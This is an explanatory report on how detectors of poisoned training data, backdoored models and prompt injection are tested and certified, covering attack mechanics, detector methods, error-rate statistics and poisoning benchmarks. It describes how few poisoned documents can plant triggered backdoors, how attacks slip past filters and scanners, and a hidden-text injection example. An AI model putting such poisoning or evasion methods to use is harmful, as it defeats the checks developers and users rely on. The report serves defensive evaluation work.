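# Testing and certifying detectors of poisoned and adversarial data in AI pipelines

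## What do these detectors do, and who has to trust them?

A detector of poisoned or adversarial data labels data, or a model trained on that data, as clean or suspicious. Companies that train AI systems run detectors over text from the web, training examples bought from contractors, and documents that a finished system reads while it works. Some detectors instead inspect the finished model for behaviour that somebody hid in it. A detector can be a filter of a few lines of code or a large language model instructed to review training data.

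A detector has to find content that an attacker planted and may have disguised, unlike an ordinary cleaning script, which removes duplicates and broken text. The buyer sees the items a detector flags but seldom learns what it missed, so the buyer has to rely on someone else's evidence that the tool works.

### One page on its way into a model

A page on a gardening site might contain an article by the site's owner and, below it, a comment by a stranger. A crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the page, and extraction software strips out the menus and layout to leave plain text. Filters then remove text that is too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. The remaining text goes into the pre-training corpus, the very large body of text from which a language model first learns. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples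 that show how it should behave. Months later, an assistant that runs on this model may fetch the gardening page again because a user has asked about tomatoes, a step called retrieval.

An attacker can plant text in comments like the stranger's. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such text would reach a corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their saved copies, they replaced the comments with their own text, and 71.9% of the replacements survived extraction. The filters used for Dolma 3, an open corpus, then let through 5.5% of what was left. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3.

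The attacker controls none of these stages directly. Site owners decide who may comment, the crawler's operator decides what to copy, and the model developer sets the filters. The filters removed most of the planted comments as a side effect of quality control. Only 7.2% of ordinary comments passed them, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between that rate and the rate for planted comments. The estimate comes from a simulation of one pipeline, and spam protection on real sites would lower it.

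Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors or crowd workers, so an attacker has to infiltrate that group. A detector fits most naturally at intake, before the contributions join the training set. In retrieval, the assistant fetches the live page, which bypasses the pre-training filters. A detector here has to check the fetched document before it reaches the model, while the user waits. Finally, many organisations download models that others have trained, and they can scan only the model itself.

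### What the attacker plants

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Graf and colleagues, for example, trained small models on text that praised Citroën cars over Renault and then measured whether the models favoured Citroën. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. This matters for detection because a victim of model poisoning may never have any data to inspect.

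A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model is trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. But in some of its training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, adding the phrase changes the model's answer from Lima to Quito. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because nobody would think to put "Quartz ledger" before the questions.

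A careful reader can spot some poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews by adding a made-up signature to favourable reviews and labelling them as negative. A person checking the labels could have noticed the mismatch. Checking labels doesn't reveal clean-label poison, because every altered item keeps a label that a human would judge correct. For example, an attacker might submit real photographs of dogs, all labelled "dog", with the same faint speck in one corner.

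In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or tool output that a model reads while doing a task. The attack does not involve training. For example, a gardening page might contain instructions, in white text on a white background, for any assistant to end its summary with a remark about penguins. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, describes a more serious case, an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account.

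In evasion, the last of these attacks, the attacker makes a small change to an input so that an untampered model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier might label a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a dog. A detector is often a classifier too, so an attacker can also use evasion against the detector.

### How little poison is enough

The best-known measurement comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. They repeated every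 configuration three times, for 72 models in all. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

so fluent prose scores low and random strings score high. Souly and colleagues took a rise of 50 after the trigger as a sign of a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The largest model had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. For that model the 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens.

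Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, so poisoning a large model would take a very large number of documents. If a fixed number is enough instead, a filter must leave fewer planted documents than that number. In this experiment, a filter that removed 60% of 250 planted documents would have left 100, too few to work. If the attacker planted 2,500, the same filter would leave 1,000, and it would have to remove 96% to leave 100.

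The finding has limits that people often leave out when they quote it. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, yet ExecutiveGov extends the finding to a model "of any size". Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic's own summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for bigger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues placed the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would have survived curation. They also did not put the gibberish models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did try a simplified version of that training on models with another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. In a model of 6.9 billion parameters, this training cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour) almost to zero.

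A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. That rate fell to 1.4% in a single run with about 2,500 poisoned documents, which suggests that 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough for more harmful behaviour.

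Whether larger models are more vulnerable seems to depend on the attacker's goal. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted brand preferences. After clean fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

### How detectors look for it

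The simplest detectors use a language model to score each text's perplexity and flag anything above a threshold. Related checks count things such as rare words, repeated phrases or the ratio of symbols to words. These methods take little enough compute to run over a whole web corpus, and they would probably have caught many of the documents in the 250-document study, because those documents ended in long runs of random tokens. But real web text is also full of oddities, so these checks flag harmless material too. They are also poorly suited to catching the most effective poison from Hu and colleagues, which was written as plain technical prose and contains little that a perplexity score or word count could detect.

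A second family of detectors examines embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each item internally. A network may give poisoned and clean items the same label for different reasons, and that difference should show in the embeddings. In activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, the developer first trains a model on the untrusted data and records the activity of its last hidden layer for every training item. An algorithm then uses these records to split the items under each label into two groups. It produces two groups even when there is no poison, so a further step has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One sign is the relative size of the groups, since clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a small group of its own.

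Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the grouping with a score. For each label they subtract the average representation from every item, find the direction *v* in which the items vary most, and compute

score = ( (representation − average) · *v* )².

The method removes the items with the highest scores and retrains the model. On a standard set of small images, 250 altered pictures under one label made a model misclassify over 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After the removal step, the error rate returned to within 1% of a clean model's. The proof that the method works requires the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the spread of each group and ε is the poisoned share. This minimum is 120σ² at a share of 5% and 6,000σ² at 0.1%, so the condition is harder to meet when the poison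 is sparser.

Both methods date from 2018, and researchers soon found weaknesses in them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images but in most trials found none of the poisoned ones, even though the search was limited to the correct class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering fails when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. Researchers still build on the approach, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but the original versions need labelled classes, which a web crawl doesn't have.

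Classifiers learn from labelled examples of good and bad content, so they depend on whoever collected the examples. Language-model judges need no such training. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a judge reads 1,000 training samples, lists suspicious themes and then removes the samples that match them. Judges can fail badly on poison that reads like normal work. In a trial reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most settings of the anomaly filters and the judge caught none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. At the retrieval stage, developers tend to combine methods. The defence in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) first runs a perplexity filter and an embedding check, which take little compute but were not enough by themselves. It then reorders suspicious passages and limits how much any single document can influence the answer.

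Scanners of finished models don't need the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It extracts fragments of memorised text from the model, picks out short strings and tests them as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, and the scanner uses signs like these to rank the candidates. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Khilar's scanner never runs the suspect model. It compares the weights (the numbers that make up the model) with those of a trusted original and a few clean variants. In tests on two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but it failed against an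 attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it. Neither scanner replaces a malware check, which looks for malicious code in the model's files.

### Who can check what

A data supplier, such as a site owner, crawl archive or labelling firm, can check where an item came from, who submitted it and when it changed. Graf and colleagues propose using such records, for example by comparing copies of a page from different crawls. But the supplier cannot see what a model will learn from the item once it is combined with billions of others.

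The detector vendor knows how its tool works and can run it against any attack it has collected or invented. But it usually has no access to the customer's data, and it cannot test against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Because the vendor also has a financial interest in the results, there is good reason for someone else to repeat its measurements.

The model developer is best placed to look for poisoned data because it has the corpus, the weights and the training records, but it doesn't know which examples are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, lists the difficulty of telling poison from legitimate but unusual data among the technique's main limitations. Good test results are little evidence that a model is clean. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against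 58.3% for the clean model.

A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, can screen the documents its system retrieves and monitor what the system does. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. Whether the deployer can also scan the model depends on what it bought. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so a deployer that reaches the model only through a company's online interface cannot use it. Such a deployer will rarely see the training data either.

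Regulators are even less able to check a detector themselves. They can read documentation and, where the law allows, demand records or commission tests. But they seldom have the corpus, the weights or a working copy of the detector, and few have staff who could run the experiments. In practice, they have to trust a statement by someone who has run them.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

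Claims about detectors come in different kinds, which sales material tends to blur. Testing produces a measurement. In an invented example, a laboratory runs version 2.1 of a detector on 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents at a fixed threshold, and reports that it flagged 930 of the poisoned documents and 80 of the clean ones. How far these results generalise is a statistical question. The test report does not include a judgement on whether they are good enough.

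To certify a detector, a third party compares the evidence with a stated requirement, such as flagging at least 90% of the poisoned documents in a specified test, and confirms in writing that the detector meets it. The certificate is only as useful as that requirement. Some certificates confirm only that a company follows certain procedures, which it can do faithfully while selling a detector that misses most attacks.

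In accreditation, an official body examines whether a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial enough for a defined kind of work, and recognises it if so. Accreditation is evidence of a laboratory's competence, but a detector tested there may still have failed the test.

In machine-learning papers, "certified robustness" usually means a mathematical proof that a result holds for every attack within stated limits, with no third party involved. It is clearer to call such a proof a formal guarantee and keep "certificate" for a third party's written statement.

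## How is a detector's accuracy measured, and how much testing does a claim need?

The invented laboratory test above, with 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents, produces four counts, which testers set out in a confusion table.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 930 (true positives) | 70 (false negatives, or misses) |
| Clean | 80 (false positives) | 9,920 (true negatives) |

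If a detector flags 930 of 1,000 poisoned documents, its true-positive rate, or recall, is 93% and its miss rate is 7%. If it also flags 80 of 10,000 clean documents, its false-positive rate is 0.8%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 930 out of 1,010, or 92%. Unlike the other rates, precision depends on how much poison the tester put in. With only 10 poisoned documents among the 10,000 clean ones, the same detector would flag about 9 poisoned documents and 80 clean ones, so its precision would be roughly 10%.

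### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold the operator picks. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean items. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, explains this area as the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

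Some detectors state a probability *p* that an item is malicious. Cross-entropy measures how good these probabilities are. With *y* = 1 for a malicious item and *y* = 0 for a clean one, it is

cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ [ *y* · log *p* + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*) ],

and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores log 2, or 0.693. Confident mistakes cost the most, since a malicious item that the detector rated at 1% adds 4.6 to the sum and one that it rated at 40% adds only 0.9. TrojAI, a US programme that tests detectors of backdoored models, uses this measure. The pass mark in its first round, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), was 0.3465, half the score for always answering 50%.

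Cross-entropy can improve while detection stays the same. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) rescaled the probabilities from Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector of prompt injections, to make them less extreme. This cut the larger version's cross-entropy from 5.06 to 1.10 but didn't change the order of its scores, so the area under the curve stayed at 0.757. At the default threshold, the detector still missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks.

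### Why a large area can hide weak detection

Suppose that 2% of clean items score higher than every attack, and that every attack scores higher than the remaining 98%. The area under the ROC curve is then 0.98, which looks excellent. But an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives must set the threshold among those high-scoring clean items, above every attack, so the detector catches nothing. The area averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they would flag half the clean data.

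Real detectors show the same pattern in a milder form. Lan and colleagues ran four detectors on 47,611 inputs and measured areas from 0.71 to 0.90. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) covers detectors that read a model's internal activity to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. In 11 of 16 detector-model pairings, the detector had an area of 0.85 or more on at least one family of attacks but caught under 20% of that family, even at a 5% false positive rate.

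The choice of measure can also change which detector looks better. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector was slightly ahead of another on an overall measure of ranking, but trailed it by 0.850 to 0.937 when the comparison covered only false-positive rates below 10%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that the operator could handle. A buyer can ask for a simpler measure, the true-positive rate at one stated false-positive rate, with a threshold that the vendor fixed before the test.

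A false-positive rate needs a unit, such as per window or per document. Many detectors cut a long document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each of N windows has a false-positive rate *p*, and the errors are independent, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document.

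### When poison is rare

A developer runs a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% over 100 million documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. Few vendors would be embarrassed by those rates. The results are

- poisoned documents flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 99,999,000 = 999,990
- precision: 950 / (950 + 999,990) = 0.095%

so fewer than one flag in a thousand is right. In general, if π is the share of items that are malicious,

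precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR ),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one clean document in 105,000.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still have no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied that share.

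One of the researchers' own detectors had an area under the curve of 0.879, but they calculated that only 7.6% of its alerts would be right if attackers had hijacked 2% of the sessions. The kind of clean data mattered about as much as the share of hijacked sessions. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, was 11.7% when all the clean sessions were ordinary ones and 3.9% when all of them were harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the clean data used to calculate it.

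How much false positives matter depends on what happens to flagged items. If a person spent one minute on each of the million flagged documents, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours. A developer with plenty of web text might delete them all and lose 1% of the corpus. Some filters remove a larger share of clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a poison filter for captioned images that removed 5% to 10% of collections from a single source and 20% of a mixed collection, although none contained poison.

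Detectors used with agents need a lower false-positive rate, because one false flag can stop a whole task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors on harmless tool outputs, such as a message confirming a new password. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of these outputs at its default threshold, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

### Items caught and attacks stopped

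If an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95%, a developer who deletes everything it flags still has 50 of them. If the attacker plants 5,000, the same rate leaves 250, which is the number that gave Souly and colleagues a working backdoor. So a tester has to choose between an item-level test, which counts how many bad items the detector caught, and an outcome-level test, which checks whether the attack still works on the model trained afterwards.

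Neither result can be calculated from the other without knowing how many items the attacker plants and how many the attack needs. A filter might stop an attack without recognising any poison, by discarding most of it along with ordinary text, as the quality filters did with Graf and colleagues' planted comments. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), web-data filters kept poison from published attacks at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean text.

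Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured results for both individual examples and trained models. They hid backdoors in data that also raised a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. A perplexity filter caught between 0% and 2.8% of the poisoned examples at 5% false positives, because the poisoned text was more fluent than the clean data. Attack success rates on the trained models ranged from 82% to 100%. On two of the three tasks, the area under the ROC curve was below 0.1, so reversing the filter to flag the most fluent text might have worked well, which tests of the trained models alone would not have shown.

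Outcome-level tests need a careful definition of success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted false passages for an assistant that answers from retrieved documents. They recorded its answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, each with and without a defence. In one set of 100 questions, the attacker's answer appeared 60 times without the defence and 60 times with it. The defence removed it from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others.

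Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed answers. Of the 20 removals, 16 were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the assistant mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. A language model that judged whether each answer endorsed the claim counted 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it. The defence therefore looks useless or fairly strong depending on which scoring rule is applied to the same saved answers.

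The four conditions would also suit a filter for training data. A tester would train a model on clean data and on poisoned data, each with and without the filter, and preferably repeat each run several times because training is partly random. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but pre-training at least four models is so expensive that testers will usually have to use small ones and argue that the result holds for larger ones.

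### How many tests a claim needs

Vendors like to report that a detector missed nothing. Suppose its true miss rate is *m* and the tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A test of 300 trials without a miss supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, and 3,000 trials without a miss support a limit of 0.1%. Kaur (2026) gives the more exact figures of 299 and 2,995 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Smaller tests provide little evidence about rare failures. A detector that misses one attack in 1,000 would complete 300 trials without a miss 74% of the time. A single miss in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

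When a test produces errors, testers of fingerprint and face recognition use a "rule of 30". *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) explains that with 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. Observing 30 errors takes about 3,000 trials if the expected miss rate is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. In the example of 100 million documents, half the flags would be right only if the detector flagged no more than one clean document in 105,000. To support a claim of that rate, a tester would need to run the detector on about 315,000 clean documents and get no false positives. That much web text is easy to get, but someone has to check that it is clean.

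### Three thousand variants of ten attacks

All these figures assume independent trials. A tester with ten attack methods can generate 300 variants of each by changing the wording, the trigger or the position in the document. But a detector that recognises one variant will probably recognise most of the others, so the 3,000 results contain much less information than results from 3,000 separate attacks would. Mansfield and Wayman make the same point about biometric testing, where ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000.

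Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of variants per method and ρ is the correlation between results within a method, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. The table applies this correction to 3,000 trials without a miss.

| Correlation within a method (ρ) | Effective trials | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
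|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If the correlation is 1, the tester has in effect run ten trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about related benchmark questions: a perfectly correlated group counts as one observation. Kaur calls putting the effective number of trials into the formula a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure. Standard methods can give inaccurate intervals when the test is small. In simulations with grouped questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

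If a detector misses nothing in a test, the tester can't estimate the correlation between trials from the data, because every trial has the same outcome. The tester has to use a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one. It usually makes more sense to spend the budget on testing more attack methods than on testing more variants of each method.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Even with 3,000 independent trials, the limit of 0.1% applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks. Suppose a detector catches every attack except one kind, which makes up 0.05% of the tester's collection. The miss rate on that collection is 0.05%, so the claim of at most 0.1% is true. An attacker who discovers this weakness will use only that kind of attack, and the detector will miss every one. More trials would measure the average miss rate over the collection more precisely, but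 the attacker is looking for the worst case. Kaur makes the more general point that a clean result on one distribution of inputs sets no upper limit on failures in another unless something links the two.

Detection rates can vary widely between benchmarks even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Liu tested fifteen detectors on public collections of attacks that were not written with the tested detector in mind. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its developers had trained it on part of the first benchmark. A confidence interval around either figure would not have included the other. Liu treats all the detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who targets a particular detector would lower them.

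When Abbasi and colleagues altered a single feature that an attacker controls, the share of attacked sessions that one detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. This is a small indication of how far a detection rate can fall, and they did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked.

Claims about false-positive rates are easier to support, since most clean data comes from people who don't know the detector exists. A random sample of the developer's own corpus is a reasonable guide to the rest. Liu's results fit this. When detectors were ranked by false positives on two agent benchmarks, the rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.67, compared with only 0.28 when they were ranked by detection.

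Biometric testers knew about this gap. The error rates in Mansfield and Wayman's guide are for "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone. The guide doesn't cover the skill and methods of active impostors, so its rules for test size work for accidental matches. A buyer who applies those rules to a poison detector is assuming that attackers don't try to evade it.

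A tester can instead hire people to attack the detector. Kaur points out that a whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred attacks and adjusts each one after seeing the last result. A second trial requires a different person who starts again and shares nothing with the first. If ten such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the next one's chance of success is still 26%. That limit covers only attackers with similar skill, time and access, and the failures are little evidence that the detector is strong unless the same people can beat one known to be weak.

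## What do the public benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

Few buyers can pay for ten independent campaigns against a detector, so most rely on public benchmarks. A poisoning benchmark is usually a static test set, a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the detector under test. Anyone can repeat the test cheaply and compare results. But most well-known benchmarks measure how well attacks work, and only some measure how well detectors find them.

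### How a poisoning benchmark is built

The builder first specifies an attack. Fendley and colleagues divide this into four choices: which items to poison, what trigger to use, what behaviour to plant, and whether the attacker supplies only data or a finished model. Suppose the trigger is the word "pls" and the behaviour is a gloomy tone. The builder adds "pls" to some ordinary instructions and pairs those with gloomy answers. The same instructions without "pls" keep neutral answers, so the model learns that the tone depends on the word. The builder then mixes the poisoned examples into clean data at a set rate, fine-tunes a model on the mixture, and fine-tunes a control model on the clean data alone.

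The control matters because a clean model sometimes shows the target behaviour by chance. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, planted the names of companies and politicians in a model's answers and scored each attack with two differences:

attack success = *f*(trigger) − *f*(clean model)

stealth = 1 − | *f*(no trigger) − *f*(clean model) |

Here *f* is the share of answers that mention the planted name. If a poisoned model mentions Tesla in 60% of answers with the trigger and 2% without it, and the control mentions it in 1%, attack success is 59% and stealth is 99%.

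A stealth score of 99% means that the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. It doesn't show that a detector would miss the poison, because nobody has yet tried to detect it. Other benchmarks use "stealth" to mean how little the trigger changes a text's meaning and perplexity, or how rarely the planted content appears in unrelated tasks. Rating a detector requires running it on the poisoned data or the trained models and counting what it finds.

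### Benchmarks that rate attacks

PoisonBench covers preference data, which teaches a model what people like through pairs of answers with one marked as better. It tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With 3% of the data poisoned, average attack success ranged from 0.7% to 82%, and larger models were not consistently safer. In an attack meant to make Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, the success rate was 5.6% when the trigger was an everyday question and 96.6% when it was a single out-of-place word. A benchmark with only the everyday question would have made this model look resistant.

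*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attacks, including some that edit a model's weights or internal activity directly. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 attacks on 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. Both tested BadNets, an old attack, on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same collection of film reviews, but *BackdoorLLM* reports an attack success rate of 100% and *ELBA-Bench* reports 51.5%. The reviews have only two possible labels, and Li and colleagues found that the original model already gave the attacker's label 54% of the time. The backdoor in *ELBA-Bench* may therefore have had almost no effect, and a detector that found nothing in that model would not obviously be wrong.

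BackdoorLLM also includes seven defences. One is a detector that uses GPT-4 to judge whether an input contains a trigger. It struggled with backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. The other six try to remove or suppress the backdoor, and their results depended heavily on what the backdoor made the model do. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 84% to 0.09%. For backdoors that switch off a model's safety rules, the average success rate was still 42% with CleanGen and between 83% and 86% with the other five.

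The baseline for that second comparison is uncertain. The undefended attack success rate is 96% in the paper's defence results, but the five figures behind this average are identical to those the paper reports for a different task, labelling film reviews. In the main attack results, the undefended rate is 84%. If that is the right baseline, five of the six defences had practically no effect.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, used no trigger string, so a scanner that searches for one has nothing to find. Their poisoned model inserts a chosen name, year, place or animal whenever it does a particular kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. They fine-tuned 12 models on 10 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. Averaged over 16 versions of the attack, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of the targeted outputs, and the best version exceeded 70% on 11 of the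 12 models. The content appeared in 0.47% of outputs on other tasks, although one version reached 6.6%.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detectors that work without training data or a clean version of the model. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but can't be certain that anyone poisoned the model. An auditor who downloads an open model is roughly in this position. The task is to recover the trigger, so ToxScreen does not test filters for training data.

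The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It has five kinds of trigger:

- a single token, the "pls" of the example above
- a phrase of several tokens that states the year
- a concept, for which the training data uses several descriptions of Joe Biden but never the name that later serves as the test
- a style, in which the whole prompt is rewritten in Gen Z slang
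- a context, in which any discussion of a certain person sets off the behaviour.

The four planted behaviours are answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, labelling harmful messages as safe, taking a strongly negative tone, and being negative about one named person. Poison makes up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning mixture, with 10% used for most models. The researchers also varied the trigger's position in the prompt and trained a matched clean control for every configuration.

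Some backdoors rarely worked on certain models. Even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the largest, compared with 71% to 85% on the other four. The strongest backdoor for labelling harmful messages as safe succeeded 100% of the time on three models but 15% on another. A tester who counts every poisoned model as a positive case would penalise detectors for missing backdoors that rarely work.

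The simplest detection method, token look-up, did best. The tester inserts one candidate string at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, as ordinary jailbreaks do.

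This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real auditor knows neither the trigger nor its position. For a single-token trigger, the auditor could try the model's whole vocabulary, but that would take a lot of compute, since the test as run already needs about 3.6 million responses per model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion two-token phrases, so the same search would not find a longer trigger unless somebody had already guessed it.

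The look-up also fails when almost anything sets off the behaviour. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That may be true, but some of their models were fairly easy to jailbreak without the trigger, and this is hard to distinguish from the effect of poor safety training.

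To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how the model's refusal mechanism depends on the input and the weights together. Let *B* be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, θ the weights of its last layers and *x* the input. They compute

M = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*,  σ₁ = the largest singular value of M,

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with candidate *c* / σ₁ without it.

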